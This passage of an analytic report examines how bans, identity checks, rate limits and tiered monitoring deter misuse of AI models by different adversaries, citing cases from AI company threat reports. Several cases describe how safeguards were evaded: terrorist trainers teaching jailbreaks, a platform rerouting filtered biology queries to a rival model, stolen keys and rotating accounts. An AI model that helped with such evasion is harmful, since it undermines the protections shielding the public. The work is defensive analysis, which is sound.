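The rule also depends on the attacker's own estimates, which may be wrong. For example, a monitor that nobody outside the company knows about can't deter attackers, even if it can catch them.

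### Seven kinds of adversary

The entries below are judgments, not measurements. The last column gives the cost or shortage that seems most likely to determine whether the attack happens.

| Adversary | Money and skill | Queries needed | Fear of prosecution | Alternatives | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual rule-breakers | Little of either | A few | High, if they think about it | Search engines, other chatbots | Effort |
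| Lone violent actors | Little of either | A few to dozens | Often low | Attacks that need no AI | Being noticed beforehand |
| Terrorist groups | Some money, uneven skill | Few for ordinary attacks, perhaps hundreds for a biological weapon | Low | Several chatbots, help from allied groups | Skill, and access over a long project |
| Fraudsters | Proceeds pay for accounts | Thousands to millions | Low across borders | Any fluent model | Cost per victim |
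| Cybercriminals | Varied skill, often stolen access | Thousands or more | Moderate | Other models, hired hackers | Labor per target |
| Influence operations | A sponsor pays | Hundreds to thousands | Low abroad | Any fluent model, human writers, copying | Reaching an audience |
| States | Plenty of both | As many as they like | Almost none at home | Their own experts and models | Abilities that only the best closed models have |

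Money limits attackers in very few of these rows. It matters most for fraud and cybercrime, where attackers have to make a profit on each victim.

### People who need only a few answers

Casual rule-breakers ask out of curiosity, or to see whether the model will answer. They value an answer so little that a refusal or a request for ID probably stops them. Most would do no harm with an answer, so a company may gain more from not mistaking them for serious attackers than from deterring them.

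Someone planning violence alone may also need only a few answers, but cares far more about the result. Timm and colleagues note that lone actors have used models to plan mass shootings and bombings. DW reports that the 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help.

A stabbing requires no technical advice, and a request for help with an essay may contain little for a filter to block. Refusing the request would probably have changed the manifesto more than the attack. This fits the argument in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI is likely to reinforce existing trends, including lone-actor violence, rather than create entirely new forms of terrorism.

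The threat of prison also does little to deter someone who expects to die or be arrested in the attack. Noticing the plan and acting on it can still help, which is why the decision about a police referral mattered so much in the Tumbler Ridge case.

### Why bioterrorism and cybercrime need different limits

Redwood Research compares two threats that need very different levels of protection. In bioterrorism, a few hundred answered queries could turn a failed project into a catastrophe, so the company deploying the model has to stop almost every attempt.

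Cybercrime already has many skilled workers, and Redwood estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are employed as hackers. Unless a model is vastly better than they are, it increases the damage mainly by making hacking labor cheaper, which takes many queries. Redwood suggests that to keep cybercrime damage below $100 million, a company might only have to limit cybercrime queries to 100,000. Both figures are assumptions, and together they imply average damage of $1,000 per query.

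Suppose attackers send 10 million harmful queries and the company stops 99% of them. The remaining 100,000 would just meet the cybercrime target. If they were all about biological weapons and each project needed 200, they would be enough for 500 projects.

The difference also affects how the company monitors its service. It can remove virology knowledge from its main model, but it probably can't remove the ability to commit cybercrime without making the model worse at programming. The monitoring therefore has to be cheap enough to cover every user. In Redwood's plan, weak models check every input, and stronger ones check a random sample plus anything that looks suspicious. People might read the most suspicious 0.01% of inputs, compared with 0.1% in the biology example.

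Redwood suggests that if the company can't require identity checks on its main service, it should estimate the total number of cybercrime queries and the damage they are likely to cause, and introduce the checks once that damage passes a threshold. This approach would be inexcusable for biological weapons, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

A limit on total volume works well only if the damage is spread fairly evenly over the queries. Anthropic describes a case in which a criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. If such an intrusion took 500 queries and brought in $2 million, 100,000 queries would allow 200 intrusions and $400 million in payments. The company setting the limit would also be estimating damage from the queries it detected, so worse monitoring would lower its estimate.

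Anthropic argues that autonomous AI makes previously marginal targets worth attacking, because it lowers the skill and labor each campaign takes while leaving the potential payoff largely unchanged. For example, if a small business is worth $300 to an attacker on average, attacking it loses money when the labor costs $500 per target but becomes profitable when the labor costs $50.

A company can raise the attacker's costs again without blocking every query. If each target takes 100 queries and 5% of queries lead to a ban, the attacker loses an average of five accounts per target. If accounts cost $5 each, the total cost per target is $75, including $50 in other costs, and the attack is still profitable. Raising the price to $50 an account brings the total to $300 and eliminates the profit.

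### A terrorist group with its own AI units

The most detailed field evidence on terrorists' use of AI comes from Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They said both major factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and reviews after missions. The prevailing view had been that jihadist groups were adopting AI slowly.

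The group seems to have mainly lacked skill, and it addressed this by training people. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both factions set up dedicated AI units and that ISIS liaisons taught commanders how to get past safety filters. If one trainer spends 100 hours learning to jailbreak a model and then teaches 50 commanders, the trainer's learning time averages two hours per commander.

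A ban from any one model would have left the group with four others. DW lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok among the models the group used, and ADF Magazine adds DeepSeek. ADF Magazine also quotes Juelich as writing that users got around "some safeguards", so others may have worked.

The Decoder describes how one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. Fear of punishment probably did very little to deter this faction, since leaders who accept such losses are unlikely to worry about losing an account or being prosecuted in California. The episode is also a good reason not to treat use of a model as proof that the model helped.

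These are the recollections of 27 people who left the group, and they can't show how well the group would have done without AI. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Either way, the interviewees had already left, so much of their experience was probably with older models and weaker safeguards.

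The reported uses also involve conventional weapons. Advice on maintaining a rifle takes only a few queries, which gives a provider few chances to detect the user. Developing a biological weapon would require the long series of queries that Redwood's argument depends on. Over that time, a group that shares accounts and trains its members in person would leave more traces than one careful person.

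### Criminals who pay per victim, or don't pay at all

In April 2026, a China-based app studio used Claude to run fake personas on a network of more than 20 dating apps. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages over two weeks, from more than 4,700 personas to at least 25,000 people, or about 94 messages per person. If each message cost one cent, the studio spent about 94 cents on each victim, while victims bought in-app coins to continue the conversation.

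Refusals added almost nothing to the cost, because Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges.

Bans would have added little more to the studio's costs. If the company had closed each account after 1,000 messages and a replacement had cost $5, bans would have added half a cent per message, or 47 cents per victim. The studio would still have made money on any victim who spent more than about $1.41.

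The studio's scarcest resources were probably its apps' places in the Apple and Google stores and the real people it recruited for the live video calls that the personas couldn't make. These are the equivalent of Herley's money mules. Anthropic banned the accounts and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded store review, which may have hurt the studio more than the bans did. Anthropic doesn't report whether the studio came back.

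In another of Anthropic's cases, a lone French-speaking hacktivist paid nothing for queries. The attacker targeted European political parties, media organizations and think tanks in the spring of 2026, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys to other customers' accounts. The attacker got inside at least 14 of the 42 organizations that Anthropic tracked as targets.

Raising the price of a new account does nothing here, as in the Storm-2139 case. The activity also appears under the victim's name, which lowers the attacker's chance of being caught. The model supplied much of the labor and skill that would once have required a team.

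Whether these costs deter an attacker also depends on motive. A criminal gives up on a target that costs more to attack than it pays, but a hacktivist who wants to expose members of a political party doesn't need to make a profit. Of the costs in the rule, the risk of prosecution is probably the most likely to deter the hacktivist, but stolen keys reduce that risk.

### Influence operations are short of readers, not text

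The cases OpenAI reported in 2026 suggest that losing access to a model is a fairly small setback for a propaganda operation. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel. They reached ChatGPT through VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. They used it mainly for social media posts about the institute's articles.

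The articles themselves didn't come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere. Copying is even cheaper than generating text, and no AI company can prevent an operation from doing it. This operation lacked an audience. Typical posts got few views, although the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

OpenAI banned another Russian group in October and rated its operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of reach, the first it had disrupted at that level. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), these operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, so a ban would have slowed their reporting. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. They also took credit for events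 they had nothing to do with, so their reports are poor evidence of success.

The Iranian operation that OpenAI banned at the same time depended more on the model. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish English articles and write pitches to editors under seven fake names, and OpenAI found almost 100 of their articles in small and medium outlets. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 but the same operators' social media comments only Category 2. ChatGPT helped with both, so the articles presumably rated higher because editors agreed to publish them. Checking contributors' identities would probably hinder such an operation more than another ban.

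Replacing accounts is also cheap at this scale. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines. At $5 each, the accounts would have cost $145. Anthropic banned the accounts and expects the operator to try again, so it built detection around the operation's behavior instead of its account details. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes such a return by a likely Russian operation, which used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models.

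### States and the researchers they support

States can pay for as many accounts as they need, and people working for a state have little reason to fear prosecution at home. Two of Anthropic's biology cases show what the defenses can still achieve. Both involved working scientists whose research could help prevent disease as well as cause it, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

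In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Many were virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. Anthropic banned every account it could connect to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified other AI companies and government authorities.

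The operator was back within days of the bans. Within weeks, the platform's developers were working from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The filter blocked Claude's answers to the most sensitive biology questions, so the developers changed the platform to send those questions to another company's more permissive models. The virus research continued, and Claude again gave some editorial help with it.

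In the other case, a researcher outside the United States was studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked the subject. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model would have given.

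Here the filters pushed someone to a less capable model, which gave them less help even though they kept access. This is the best result for robust filters among these cases, though the estimate comes from the company that built them. The chikungunya platform avoided the same kind of filter by switching to a competitor, so the benefit lasts only while the alternatives are worse.

A ban can also come too late. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

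Blocking whole institutions would be blunter and would mostly affect ordinary science. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian work.

### Who appears in the threat reports

All the company cases involve people who got caught, so they leave out attackers who were deterred or never detected. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases and writes that they "aren't typical misuse".

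Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful attackers use a model, and the company catches 80% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. It catches 90 attackers and misses 110. Careless attackers make up 89% of the known cases, although they are half of the total, so someone who reads only those cases would overestimate how often attackers make mistakes and how well the monitoring works.

The largest set of cases has the same problem. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out other bans that lacked enough detail about what the user had done, so an account that Anthropic closed after one suspicious request would probably not have qualified.

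Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More attackers were asking for help with operating inside networks they had already entered. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Because the score measures how concerning a case is, it can't be used to count successful attacks.

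Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. This supports the idea that models are making skill less of a limit for cybercriminals, but only among people Anthropic caught. If the most skilled attackers are better at avoiding bans, the sample is missing accounts that would have strengthened the correlation.

Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report, a distillation campaign, involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Selection also makes it hard to tell whether strong safeguards deterred or blocked other attackers. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and attackers may have used it without being noticed or found that an older model was good enough.

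Juelich's Boko Haram interviews are valuable partly because they could reveal use that no AI company had detected. Her sample is also selective, since it includes only people who survived, left the group and agreed to talk. But she and the companies are unlikely to have missed the same people for the same reasons, and both found attackers who use several models and get around some safeguards.

### When another company's model will do

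Attackers who already use several models can switch with almost no effort if one provider bans them, because the other providers' tools are in place. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for suggested replies and pictures.

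FAR.AI measured large differences in attack costs between models, which make switching attractive. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists stopped by one model's safeguards could "shop around" for another. When several companies sell the same capability, deterrence therefore depends on the lowest attack cost among them, over which the best-defended company has little influence.

Companies can do more against misuse when they share what they know. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to its platform, and the tip led Anthropic to someone in Kenya who was using Claude to mass-produce political posts that looked like grassroots opinion. Anthropic removed that account too. Suppose a banned user opens an account with each of five companies, and each company has an independent 20% chance of recognizing them. If the companies act alone, the user will probably keep at least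 four accounts. If one detection leads all five to act, there is a 67% chance that the user loses every account.

That arrangement would also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a customer, that customer could lose access to all five, so companies should probably share evidence that others can check, not just lists of names.

### Models with no accounts to ban

An open-weight model is a trained model that its developer publishes for anyone to download. An attacker who runs a private copy has no account to lose, no rate limit and no reviewer reading the exchanges. The attacker can also try as many jailbreaks as they like, or retrain the model to stop refusing. Running a private copy removes the whole cost of replacing accounts from the earlier budget. The attacker still has to pay for computing, needs the skill to set the model up, and is limited by what the model can do.

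A hosting company can monitor the account of anyone who rents an open model from it, but another host can offer the same model the next day.

Redwood Research accepts that its plan for monitoring and bans doesn't help at all with open models. It suggests that developers not release models that make biological weapons much easier to build, at least until defenses against those weapons are strong enough. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, pointed out that dangerous open models become cheaper to produce as hardware and algorithms improve, and asked what kind of monitoring could stop groups or wealthy individuals from training their own. The reply was that the post covers only what a company can do about its own customers.

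Open models weaken deterrence more when they are closer to the best closed models, and the gap varies by task. There was no gap on the software flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5, since one of the other models that could find them, Kimi K2.7, comes from a family whose weights Moonshot publishes. Open models won't help attackers find flaws that only Mythos-class models can find until they catch up. F5 argued in August that open models were closing the gap in capability but not in security.

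Attackers' own choices also give a rough idea of the gap. Anthropic banned a China-based defense researcher who used Claude to build targeting software for electronic warfare and who also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network. Using Claude meant exposing a military project to an American company, and the researcher would have had little reason to do that if the self-hosted model had been as good. The same reasoning applies to everyone who buys fake accounts or steals keys to reach a closed model, although some may find this more convenient than running their own.

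Suppose people attempt some attack 100 times a year. With the best closed model and no safeguards, 30 attempts succeed. With the best open model, 20 succeed, and with no AI, 5 do. If perfect safeguards on the closed model send everyone to the open one, successes fall from 30 to 20, so the safeguards prevent 10 successful attacks a year. A safety case that compares the closed model with no AI would count 25 prevented attacks, which would be correct only if there were no open models.

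The benefit also ends when open models catch up. If that takes six months, the safeguards will have prevented five attacks in total. The delay may have value beyond the attacks prevented, because defenders can use it to repair software or improve detection of disease outbreaks.

However, some attackers give up instead of switching. If 40% give up when the closed model refuses, the other 60% succeed 12 times a year with the open model, and the safeguards prevent 18 attacks instead of 10. Casual users and people acting on impulse seem the most likely to give up, and states and organized criminals the least likely. An arrest prevents more misuse than a ban because it takes away the attacker's access to every model, including the open ones.
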